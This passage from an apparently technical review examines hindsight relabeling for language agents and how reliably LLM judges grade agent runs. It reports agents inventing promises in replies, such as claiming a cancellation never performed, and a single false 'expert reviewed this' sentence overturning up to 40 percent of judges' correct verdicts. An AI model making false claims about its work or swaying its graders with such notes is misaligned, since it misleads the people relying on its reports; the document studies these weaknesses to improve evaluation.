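The chance c is 0.2. After a success, c′ is 1, so the weight is 0.2 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or one third. After a failure, c′ is 0, so the weight is 0.2 ÷ 0.1, or 2. The 120 successes now count as 40 and the 80 failures as 160, which gives 40 out of 200, the true rate of 0.2. In practice, Schramm and colleagues limited how large or small the weights could be, accepting some remaining bias to make training more stable.

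The correction worked in simulation. At a traffic light, the agent trained with ordinary relabeling learned to run the red light, while the corrected agent waited. A robot throwing a ball to a target, with a 50 percent chance of wind, succeeded 75 percent of the time with the correction and 55 percent without it. In a navigation task with an unreliable shortcut, the corrected agent succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time and the uncorrected agent about 50 percent. On a physical robot, the corrected agent reached six of ten goals and the uncorrected agent four, too small a difference to show much. The correction didn't reduce performance on three deterministic robot-arm tasks.

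An agent that works in text lacks most of what the correction needs. Schramm and colleagues trained a network to predict how likely an agent was to reach each goal from each state. A robot's goal is a set of coordinates, so the network can learn from nearby goals, but a purchasing agent's goal is a sentence and its state is the whole conversation so far. Nobody can sample evenly from all possible requests, and a random request would usually have nothing to do with the run. The proof also assumes that the current state includes everything that affects what happens next, but a supplier's willingness to give discounts is hidden. That assumption may matter less than the others, because the method still worked in the throwing task, where the wind was hidden too. The correction also takes about 2.5 times as many network evaluations, which adds little computation for a robot's network but a lot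 for a language model.

### When the model imitates relabeled runs

Developers of language agents mostly use relabeled runs for imitation, so no algorithm estimates the value of each action. Luck still distorts what the model learns, because the model copies whatever action appears most often in the examples.

Suppose action A is again asking for a discount, which works 20 percent of the time, and action B is offering to buy more in return for a lower price, which works 50 percent of the time. In 1,000 past runs, the agent chose A 900 times and reached G in 180 of those runs, and it chose B 100 times and reached G in 50. The developer therefore has 230 examples for G, and 78 percent of them use A. A model trained on them will mostly ask for a discount, although B is 2.5 times as likely to work.

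If every run was an attempt at G, this is still progress. The agent chooses A less often, and its success rate rises from 23 to about 27 percent. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyzes this kind of imitation as a way to improve an agent. But the improvement is slow. If the developer collects new runs and repeats the training, the share of A falls to 59 percent and then 37 percent, so the agent needs three rounds of training before it chooses the better action most of the time.

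Relabeling can also make an agent worse, because it combines runs that had different goals. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 users asked for G, and the agent already chose B for 80 of them, which gave it a 44 percent success rate on those requests. It nearly always chose A for everyone else, so the overall share of A was still 90 percent. If the developer relabels every run that reached G, 78 percent of the examples again show the agent choosing A, and training on them lowers its success rate on requests for G from 44 to about 27 percent.

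Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, prove that this can happen, and that repeating the procedure can make the agent steadily worse. They describe imitation of relabeled runs as first averaging the agent's behavior over all the goals it was pursuing, then making each action more likely in proportion to its chance of reaching the new goal. The second step always helps, but not always enough to make up for the harm done by the averaging. In their simplest example, training reduced the agent's reward by 13 percent. More data or a larger model doesn't solve the problem.

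Their correction trains another model on the same runs without showing it the goals, so it learns how often the agent takes each action overall. In the discount example, the goal-aware model gives A a probability of 0.78 and the other model gives it 0.90, a ratio of 0.87. For B the ratio is 0.22 ÷ 0.10, or about 2.2. B's ratio is 2.5 times A's, which matches the ratio of their success rates. Hindsight credit assignment uses the same kind of ratio. For G, the agent earlier chose A 20 percent of the time and B 80 percent. Multiplying those percentages by the ratios and rescaling gives about 9 percent A and 91 percent B, which raises the success rate to about 47 percent.

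On a set of standard simulated tasks, the correction improved results by a median of only 3 percent. The median improvement was 149 percent when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the tasks so that the agent favored certain actions, and 62 percent when they made some goals much more common than others. They suggest that existing benchmarks may be accidentally easy for relabeling because their data are close to evenly spread. Deployment logs are likely to be skewed in both ways, since users repeat common requests and agents favor certain actions.

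This correction is more practical for a language agent than the one in *USHER*. A developer can fine-tune another copy of the model on the runs with the requests removed. At each step the agent would then have to propose several actions and compare their probabilities under both copies. This takes more computation but needs no list of all possible goals. Eysenbach and colleagues' full guarantee has another condition that is much harder to meet. A relabeled run can be used in training only if the old agent would have been about as likely to produce the whole run under the new goal as under the original one. If each of 2,000 tokens were 1 percent more likely under the new request, the whole run would be about 440 million times as likely, so nearly every long text run would fail to meet the condition. The researchers left it out of their main experiments because they found they didn't need it.

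### Steps meant for another goal

Other researchers have found biases in relabeling that don't depend on luck. Lanka and Wu (2018), in *ARCHER*, argue that relabeling treats the recorded action as the one the agent would have chosen for the new goal, even though the agent would often have been unlikely to choose it. They give relabeled successes better rewards than real ones, which pushes the agent toward the recorded actions. On two simulated robot-arm tasks, this sped up learning and the opposite weighting slowed it, although ordinary relabeling sometimes caught up later.

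A developer could easily apply such weights to text, but they don't restore the missing unlucky outcomes. In the discount example, doubling the reward of relabeled successes raises the apparent value of asking to 1.0 and of collecting quotes to 0.9, so the agent still wrongly chooses to ask.

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when an algorithm learns from several relabeled steps at once. This spreads the reward to more steps but introduces an error, because the later steps show what the old agent did for the old goal. Suppose the purchasing agent, given a looser cap, would now stop after the third look-up. The relabeled record still contains all seven, so the opening search gets the blame for four unnecessary look-ups. The error for n steps is:

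bias = sum, for i from 1 to n − 1, of γ^i × (value of the action the agent would now choose − value of the recorded action)

γ is a number below 1 that discounts later steps. The bias is zero when n is 1 and tends to grow with the number of steps and with the difference between the old and new behavior. It usually makes the starting action look worse than it is, whereas luck makes actions look better.

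Yang and colleagues propose two remedies. One gives less weight to estimates that cover more steps, and the other trains a model of the environment to simulate what the current agent would do. With either remedy, agents learned simulated robot tasks from fewer attempts than with ordinary relabeling. For a purchasing agent, the simulation would have to predict how suppliers reply, which is much harder than predicting how a robot arm moves. Imitation has a similar problem because the agent also copies steps meant for the old request, though AgentBrew's step weights reduce this.

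An agent may also reach a goal that doesn't last. *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore separates bias that builds up before the agent reaches a goal from bias that arises afterwards. In purchasing, a supplier might confirm an order and cancel it the next day, after the developer has relabeled the run as a success.

### Which agent tasks depend on chance

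Many of an agent's actions are close to deterministic. The same query to an unchanged database returns the same rows, and a listed price stays the same until the supplier changes it. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) relabels failed arithmetic problems by changing the target in the prompt to the result the model reached. A given calculation always has the same result, so relabeling doesn't obscure any bad luck in the outcome. The purchasing agent's seven look-ups and its comparison are also fairly safe to relabel.

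Results that depend on other people or outside services are different. A support agent may offer a refund without checking the order and happen to reach a patient customer. Relabeling would turn that run into an example of resolving a complaint quickly, but it would not if the customer had been irritated.

Outages have a similar effect. Among the failed runs Ding sorted for AgentHER, tool errors accounted for 25.4 percent on ToolBench but only 4.2 percent on WebArena, a difference Ding attributes to unreliable remote services. The keyword-based version of AgentHER's first stage marks every tool error as unrecoverable. Runs in which a service was down are therefore less likely to enter the training data than runs in which it happened to work, so the training data includes few examples of coping with an outage. Relabeling still improved results on ToolBench, so any such bias didn't cancel the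 benefit.

Better judges wouldn't remove the error, because it comes from how often lucky runs appear compared with unlucky ones. Ding argues that relabeled pairs are unbiased if the judge is perfect, but "unbiased" here means only that each accepted run is a valid way of satisfying its request. A perfect judge would accept a run that got a lucky discount as a valid answer to "get a price below 10 euros".

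A developer can avoid much of the problem by choosing new goals that the agent controls. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) studies agents that learn by imitating runs with a desired result. Such agents fail, even with unlimited data, in a game with two gambles and one action that always gives a reward of 1. The paper proves that this kind of training can reliably achieve only goals that don't depend on chance. A developer could therefore relabel the purchasing run as "ask the supplier for a discount and report the answer", which the agent satisfies whether or not it gets the discount. This keeps the unlucky runs in the data, but the model doesn't learn whether asking is worthwhile.

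When the agent can safely repeat a task, running the relabeled task also helps, because the goal is then set before chance decides the result. An action that works 20 percent of the time will usually fail when tried again. *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, which takes this approach, notes that the new run may differ from the original. In that paper, relabeling raised the share of successful runs from 50 to about 66 percent.

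### Goals that runs reach and goals that users request

Even when chance plays no part, the goals an agent happens to reach may differ from the goals users care about. In the purchasing example, the cheapest of the seven suppliers meets the cap in every relabeled request, so the model could do just as well on these examples by ignoring the cap. As with the Michelin-starred restaurant, the model gets practice in searching but none in meeting the condition the agent missed.

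AgentHER's preference training reduces this problem by teaching the model that the cap matters, but the model doesn't learn what the agent should have done instead. The problem could affect many examples, since 30.7 percent of the failed WebArena runs violated a constraint. Relabeling those runs still raised success on new tasks, where the agent had to meet every condition, so practice in the other skills was useful.

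Ding measured the difference between the relabeled and original requests with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The result was 0.31. Ding takes this as evidence that relabeling adds variety, but it is equally evidence that the training requests have moved away from the original ones. Comparing requests by general type also misses the difference that matters in the purchasing example, because requests with caps of 10 and 10.50 euros are the same type.

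A developer can use logs to measure how often users make each request, but not the quantities that *USHER* requires. The developer could then give more weight to relabeled requests that resemble common ones. However, weighting can't produce missing examples, such as a run that continues past the seventh supplier and meets the cap.

Another approach is to choose substitute goals that lead toward the requested one. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for robots whose models turn camera images and instructions into movements. It starts from a task the robot can't yet do, relabels its failures with the tasks they did accomplish, and trains on those so that progress carries over to the original task. For the purchasing agent, "find another supplier that sells this part" would be a more useful substitute than a looser cap, but only if the agent did that in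 some of the failed runs.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the bias from luck or the effect of mismatched goals in language agents trained on relabeled runs. The closest is *Lessons from Luck* (2026), which examines whether lessons written by language models let chance influence an agent's next decision. For a fairly simple direct test, researchers could build a simulated shop where discount requests succeed at a known rate, train one agent with relabeled runs and another without them, and count how often each gambles on a discount. They could also give both agents caps that none of the first seven suppliers meets, to see whether relabeling had taught the first agent to stop too early.

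## How often model judges find the step that mattered

Retrospective grading keeps the unlucky runs that relabeling leaves out, but its labels are only as accurate as the judge. To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers need runs with known faults, so they either plant a fault in a correct run or have people mark where failed runs went wrong. Judges often score much higher on planted faults, so it matters which method a study used.

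### Planted faults and paired discrimination

*trajectory-judge* planted faults in the runs of a simulated customer-support agent. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, refund the exact amount or pass the case to a person, and reply. A script follows the procedure perfectly. Another program then changes one step and replays the run, so the tools' responses stay genuine. This produced 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault.

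Four of the fault types leave the final reply unchanged. For example, if the agent refunds an order without checking eligibility, the customer still gets the same message. The outcome judge, a small 14B model called Qwen2.5, read only the request and the reply, so it had no way of seeing these faults. It still flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the faults of each type, for an overall recall (the share of faults flagged) of about half.

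It did so by flagging correct runs as well. It rejected 13 of the 17 clean runs in which the agent gave a full refund, but none of the 50 in which the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. A type of fault that can only occur in refund cases therefore got a high recall. The study corrects for this by comparing each faulty run with its clean original:

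paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on the clean runs they came from

Paired discrimination is stricter than the index J, which subtracts the flag rate on all clean runs from the flag rate on faulty ones. The outcome judge flagged 61 percent of faulty runs and 33 percent of clean ones, so its J was 0.28. Its paired discrimination was only 0.16, because many of the faulty runs came from refund cases, where the judge flagged clean runs too.

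Paired discrimination is zero for the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, because the judge reads the same text in both versions. Pairing also reduces the judge's apparent skill at catching serious faults. The judge flagged 84 percent of the faults that broke the result, such as a refund of the wrong amount, and 45 percent of those that did not. Paired discrimination for these two groups was +0.393 and +0.048, respectively. Both values came entirely from the two fault types that change the reply, in which the agent stops too early or adds an invented promise.

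The same 14B model did far better when it read every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. Whenever it detected a fault in a step the agent had carried out, it also named the right step (209 of 209). Part of the improvement came from the instructions. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on those 200 faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69.

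Even the step judge rarely checked the reply against the record. In one run, the agent told the customer it had also cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the run, and the judge approved all six steps. The judge's paired discrimination on invented promises was 0.18, nearly all of it from one of the four invented sentences.

Llama 3.1 8B failed differently, because it couldn't tell whether a run contained a fault. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, so its recall was 99 percent but its paired discrimination was about zero. It could often locate a fault that did exist, naming the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. If it were used to label steps, it would mark a step as wrong in nearly every successful run.

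That matters more in deployment, where most runs may be fine. If 5 percent of runs were faulty, about nine in ten of the outcome judge's flags would be wrong. The step judge might never flag a good run, but a test on 100 good runs can't rule out a false-flag rate of 3.6 percent. At that rate, nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

In the same study, the 14B model also ran the support desk for 60 conversations. A rule-based check found 13 bad runs, all of which ended too early. The step judge flagged only 6, although it had flagged 44 of the 50 early stops that the researcher planted. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution. Thirteen runs is a small sample, and the same model acted as agent and judge. Still, an agent's own mistakes may be harder to detect than planted ones because the agent's replies make them look reasonable.

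### A judge inside a working product

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared an automated judge with people who read every transcript from an ordering agent. Their company, Lumivate, built the agent to take food and drink orders for brands in Southeast Asia. The agent is in use, but a program generated the study's conversations, each with five to nine customer messages.

In one batch, people found nine recurring problems, and the automated check caught two of them (22 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 55 percent). In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged no failures, while people confirmed 23 defects.

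The check was better at defects that show up in a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language or a made-up statistic. It missed most of those that require comparing messages, such as the agent claiming to have added items that were not in the cart, or failing to place an order after the customer had clearly confirmed it. In one scripted conversation, the customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm anyway, so grading the agent's next step requires checking the cart for dairy.

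These figures are weaker evidence about the model than they seem, because much of the failure came from the software around it. The judge could score only whether the agent understood the request, kept to the brand's tone, and personalized the reply. Half of the 30 recurring problems that people eventually listed fit none of these criteria. The judge's scores also had no effect on whether a conversation passed, because the system failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule.

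In 125 of 220 later conversations (57 percent), the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or the order confirmation, and the judge filed 113 of them under the brand's tone. None led to a failed conversation. Zhang and colleagues plausibly conclude that the judge often noticed the defects, but a judge that suspects bugs this often may also be suspicious of good conversations, as the support-desk judge was.

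### Judges that can check the facts

A judge with tools can open the database or run the tests instead of relying on the agent's account. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protects the judge from a misleading hint. They used four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B) on five sets of tasks, including database changes, web research and software repair. Programs supplied the true result for each run.

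Each judge graded a run three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. The researchers then repeated this with one added sentence, which falsely told the judges that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. This overturned up to 40 percent of the correct verdicts. An offhand remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about one in ten.

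In one example, a judge queried a database, confirmed that all 200 rows had moved as requested, and then failed the run because of the note. Another model compared the judges' work with and without the note and classified 75 percent of Opus's harmful reversals and 67 percent of Sonnet's as cases like this, where the judge reaches the right conclusion and then overrides it. More investigation didn't help the Claude judges, whose verdicts changed more often when they had taken more turns. The correlations were only about 0.2, though, and harder runs may take more turns to check.

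Notes that stated a result shifted the judge's findings far more than notes worded as requests to check for a problem. On four of the five sets, false claims of failure did more harm than false claims of success. Simple countermeasures reduced the harm, but they also made judges ignore correct notes.

Such notes are common. A cheap model may sort runs before a better one grades them, or a reviewer may leave a comment. A developer who wants an independent grade should keep earlier verdicts out of the judge's prompt.

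### Naming the decisive step

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) compares 12 judges with experts on more than 1,300 runs by web agents. The experts labeled whole runs, not individual steps, for whether the agent succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself. It also found that rule-based checks rejected many valid runs, so a fixed program isn't always a better grader than a model.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the standard test of finding the decisive step. It contains 184 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. People marked the decisive step in each run, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. This resembles the step with the largest drop in value, which Shen and colleagues measured by restarting runs, except that the annotators had to imagine the correction.

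In early tests, reasoning models generally named the right step less than 10 percent of the time, according to *AgenTracer*, and an 8B model trained for the job outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) tested existing reward models that score each step, taking the lowest-scoring step as the predicted error, and found that they also did badly.

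Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models in *DeFA*: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Given the whole run in a single prompt, the models named the exact step in 15 to 18 percent of cases. *DeFA* instead has the model map which steps used the results of earlier ones, list suspicious steps, trace their effects, and then pick the decisive error. With this method, the same three models found the exact step in 49 to 53 percent of the runs. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong count. The method picked step 16, as the annotators had.

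The table compares these results with two other benchmarks. In each row, the researchers who reported the score also designed the "best method". "Near" means within three steps, or within five for LongRCA Bench.

| Benchmark | Average steps per run | Faults | Exact step, single prompt | Exact step, best method | Near the step, single prompt | Near the step, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
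| Who&When | 22 | Agents' own | 15–18% | 49–53% | 61–73% | 69–72% |
| Who&When Pro (300 text runs) | 8 in the full set | Planted | 68–72% | 76–80% | 89–92% | 93–95% |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 | Agents' own | 8% | 24% | 20% | 37% |

On Who&When, the elaborate method roughly triples how often the judge picks the exact step but barely changes how often it gets within three steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the single prompt did slightly better on the looser measure (72.8 against 69.0 percent). Most of the gain therefore comes from choosing correctly between neighboring steps.

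#### Why planted errors give high scores

*Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failed runs. Its pipeline replays the start of a successful run exactly and then injects an error. The builders kept only injections that turned success into failure, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, so the cause of each failure is known, which is an advantage over labels based on reading. The runs are also much shorter than those in Who&When, which probably accounts for some of the higher scores.

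Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-frequency classifier that scored each step without seeing the rest of the run. In the two agent systems that record the agent's reasoning, it found the planted error in 100 and 95 percent of runs. On the first system, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored between 56 and 59 percent. The planted errors evidently leave traces in the text that have little to do with why the run failed.

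The three large models didn't seem to rely on these traces, since rewording the faulty step barely changed the accuracy of the two that Xu and Gao checked. Models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels did rely on them. In that first system, the recorded reasoning stops at the injected error, and the fine-tuned judges scored nearly 100 percent. Their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Planted errors take little effort to produce, but a developer who trains a judge on them could easily end up with one that detects signs of planting instead of the errors themselves.

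Xu and Gao also compared methods on AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures. A small classifier trained on the internal activations of an 8B model found 78 percent of the planted errors and 31 percent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48 percent of the planted errors and 55 percent of the natural ones. This suggests that trained detectors lose the most accuracy on real mistakes, although there were only 55 natural failures and they mostly came from different kinds of task.

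#### Long runs

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures from ordinary runs of coding, travel-planning, web and other agents. A median of 48 steps followed the decisive error. One travel-planning agent recorded nightly prices as if they covered two nights, and the mistake remained after several rounds of checking, even when the agent corrected a different error in the same budget.

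With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the strongest of the existing methods found the exact step 13.2 percent of the time. These methods had scored 30 to 36 percent on Who&When with the same model. The researchers' own method, which retrieves suspicious steps, then checks whether the error was already present in earlier instructions, reached 24.1 percent. It did best on software repair (38 percent) and worst on travel planning (19 percent).

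People also find this hard. When two annotators independently marked the same run, they chose the same step 40 percent of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38 percent of the time. Experts settled the disagreements and removed unclear cases, but it is still fairer to compare a judge's accuracy with 40 percent than with 100. Agreement depends heavily on the task. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labeled each of 486 failures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.91 for customer-service runs of about 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs of about 120. When a long run contains several errors worth fixing, the choice of "decisive" step is partly a matter of opinion.

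A method can also score worse than chance at finding the exact step. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods, from simple rules to language models, on 126 of the Who&When runs. Their exact-step scores ranged from 4.8 to 45.2 percent, while picking a step at random scored 11.9 percent.

### Why more judges help less than expected

A majority vote among many judges would be very accurate if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The study used the majority answer of 100 people as the correct one.

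The formula for the number of independent votes comes from survey statistics. Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so two judges were equivalent to only 1.44 independent votes, and nine were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. At that correlation, adding more judges can't raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

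The panel of nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member 71.8 percent. A panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been fewer than one. Smarter ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and one with independent errors, even when they had access to the correct answers. On two further sets of sentence tasks, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

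*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, with ten open-weight judges providing as much evidence as 3.51 independent votes. Errors were more strongly correlated between two judges that differed only in their training seed (0.36 to 0.39) than between different models on average (0.24). Asking one model repeatedly can be even less useful. In *trajectory-judge*, using a vote among three answers from the 14B judge tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because none of the three answers had flagged the run for most of the invented promises that the vote missed.

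Kohli's test used short texts, and the correlation may differ for steps in agents' runs. His result still casts doubt on Ding's assumption that AgentHER's two judges err independently. A second opinion from a different developer's model is probably useful, but unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on about 9 percent of them.

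### Errors in the log

Even a perfect judge would mislabel steps if the log were wrong. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publicly compares agents and publishes their runs. Its airline customer-service test checks an agent's work by resetting the database and carrying out the correct actions through the same program the agent used. That program adds both the agent's actions and the checker's to one list, which the leaderboard then saved as the agent's actions.

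As a result, 68 percent of the 2,334 saved airline records contain actions that the grader took. These are usually at the end but sometimes in the middle, so cutting off the end doesn't remove them all. In 58 records, the agent called no tools, but the complete correct sequence of actions still appears. A step judge would credit the agent for work it never did, and a model trained to imitate the run would partly be imitating the grader.

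The recorded outcomes were also unreliable. The test graded a run only if it ended in a particular way, and one general-purpose agent often ended differently. About half of its runs went ungraded, and the leaderboard recorded them as failures. When Liu graded them under the original rule, the agent's success rate on the 41 tasks that use the database rose from 30 to 43 percent. Anyone grading the original records retrospectively would have asked a judge to find the mistake in runs that had succeeded. Judges readily deferred to claims of failure in Brown and colleagues' tests, so the judge might well have reported a mistake in those runs.

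The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the errors and added warnings, but the saved records remain unchanged. Ordinary deployment logs don't contain a grader's replay, but they can have the same weakness when a harness retries calls or inserts its own messages without marking them. Liu recommends tagging every recorded action with what produced it.

### Which steps get reliable labels

Judges are most reliable when the evidence for a fault is next to the step and there is a written rule for what the agent should have done. In the purchasing run, a judge reading each step should notice a price look-up for the wrong part or a recommendation above the 10-euro cap. A small model handled the equivalent checks at the support desk, so a developer may not need a large judge for them.

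Labels are much less reliable for steps the agent should have taken but didn't, such as searching for an eighth supplier. Claims in the final reply, such as a promise of next-day delivery that no supplier made, also need a separate check, as do errors that are visible only when the judge compares distant steps. The least reliable labels are those that name one step as the cause of a long run's failure.

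How much a judge's mistake matters depends on how the developer uses its answer. *SEAgent* labels every step before the first error as good, so a judge that is two steps late mislabels only two or three steps. For runs like those in Who&When, a judge that gets within three steps about 70 percent of the time could therefore produce mostly correct labels. That doesn't extend to runs as long as those in LongRCA Bench, where even the best method missed by more than five steps in 63 percent of runs. A method that acts on a single turn, such as inserting hints as Cursor does for Composer 2.5, needs the exact step however long the run is.

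Newer models have improved these figures only modestly. When given a single prompt, the models that Deng and colleagues tested in 2026 still failed to name the exact step in more than four fifths of the Who&When runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did no better than the much older GPT-4.1 on planted errors in the first system that Xu and Gao audited. Breaking the task into stages helped far more than changing the model. Neither study included the strongest models from the largest American developers, which may do better.

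## Whether a judge should see how the run ended

Judges often miss the decisive step, so a developer may want to give them more information. The easiest addition is the ending, such as the user's complaint, which gives the judge evidence that something went wrong before it looks for the mistake. But Brown and colleagues showed that judges readily accept a claim that a run failed, even when the claim is false. A true ending can also mislead the judge, because a bad result sometimes follows a sound step by chance.

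### What the ending does to human graders

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, had people read a short account of a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimate the probability of four possible endings. One group wasn't told how the war ended. Each of the other groups was told, before estimating, that one of the endings had happened. The group that wasn't told gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 percent, while the group told that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Being told that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21.3 to 38.4 percent.

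Fischhoff then asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Knowing the ending still raised their estimates, and they were mostly unaware of this. It also changed which details in the account they thought were relevant. Similarly, a grader who knows that the purchasing agent went over the cap may see its decision to stop at seven suppliers as a clear warning sign, although it looked ordinary at the time.

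In the five studies in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), students rated decisions that other people had made under uncertainty. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. The patient survives in one version and dies in the other. The students knew everything the physician knew, and the risk was the same in both versions, but they rated decisions more highly when they turned out well. Students whom the researchers asked about this said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings. Their ratings went against their own view, which is a reason to doubt that simply telling a judge to ignore the ending will work.

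Later research mostly confirms these effects. *Complexity in simulation-based education* (2016) cites a review that counted more than 800 published articles on hindsight bias, and notes that safety experts see the bias as an obstacle in accident investigations, the human work most like grading a failed run. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* (2024) concludes that both biases affect how physicians judge emergency cases afterwards. It used short written cases and warns that longer records may make the bias worse, because reviewers who know the outcome was bad search the record for signs of it. A judge grading a 60-step agent run also has a long record to search.

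The direction of hindsight bias can depend on the question. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable after learning them. Only their memory of what they had expected shifted toward the outcome, by 7.2 points. The direction of a judge's bias may also depend on what its prompt asks.

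### Language models that know the ending

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) took eight experiments originally run on people and repeated them with four language models: Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the experiment on how knowing an outcome changes judgments of legal responsibility, the models showed much larger hindsight effects than people did. Across all eight experiments, the models tended to exaggerate effects that people show, partly because the models' answers varied less. All four models are now several generations old.

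Newer studies of medical records support the same conclusion. Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Bias in Clinical Temporal Reasoning*, found that models' judgments shifted when they saw a patient's complete timeline. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) gave AI systems all the objective evidence in a hospital case, including results from later in the patient's stay, and asked what they would decide at an earlier point. The systems relied on evidence that didn't exist at that point. The study counted only explicit reliance on later evidence, so its count is a lower bound.

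The most recent test is more reassuring. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible results. The models first estimated how likely each result was. In separate sessions, Jhang told them that one result had happened and asked what they would have predicted from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at two settings) all overcorrected, giving that result a slightly lower probability than in their real forecasts. When Jhang kept the question but removed the instruction to set the result aside, the estimates rose by 3.93 percentage points for Sonnet and 0.85 for one of the Flash settings. Both increases are smaller than the 5 points Jhang had chosen in advance as the smallest effect worth attention.

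This suggests that recent models can follow an instruction to ignore a result when the question is short and asks for a probability. Grading a long run is different because the judge has to decide which of many steps to blame, and the ending can influence that choice without changing any stated probability. The situations also came from a public collection, so the models may have seen them in training.

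### When chance alone decides the ending

A fair test of outcome bias needs runs in which the quality of the decision is known and luck decides the result. *Lessons from Luck*, by Nakayashiki, uses this design, but it tests the lessons agents write for themselves rather than grades.

Nakayashiki wrote 256 artificial tasks, such as exporting sales records every night. Each task has two interchangeable tools that cost the same and a log of how often each has worked. In one example, the first tool succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the second in 145 of 240. Across the tasks, the better tool succeeds 80 to 93 percent of the time and the worse one 50 to 70 percent.

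The experiment then has three stages:

1. A scripted agent uses one of the tools. The researcher, not the tool's quality, determines whether it succeeds or fails with a temporary error, and each task has all four combinations of tool and result.
2. A language model reads the run and writes a lesson from it, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents. ReasoningBank has one instruction for successful runs and another for failed ones.
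3. A fresh session of the same model reads the log, the result of the previous run and one saved note, then names the tool it would call first next time. The note is the lesson, the lesson from the opposite result, an irrelevant fact, or a bare order to use the worse tool.

One chance failure of the better tool hardly changes the evidence about which tool is better. In the example, its success rate falls from 84.2 percent (202 of 240) to 83.8 percent (202 of 241), still far above the other tool's 60.4 percent. But models that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6 percent of next runs, compared with 0.4 percent for models that read an irrelevant note or a lesson from a success.

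The lesson had this effect only when paired with the reported failure. When the previous run had succeeded, the same lesson led to the worse tool just 0.2 percent of the time. Nakayashiki didn't test a note that mentioned the failure again without giving advice, so the experiment can't show whether the advice or the second reminder of the failure changed the choice.

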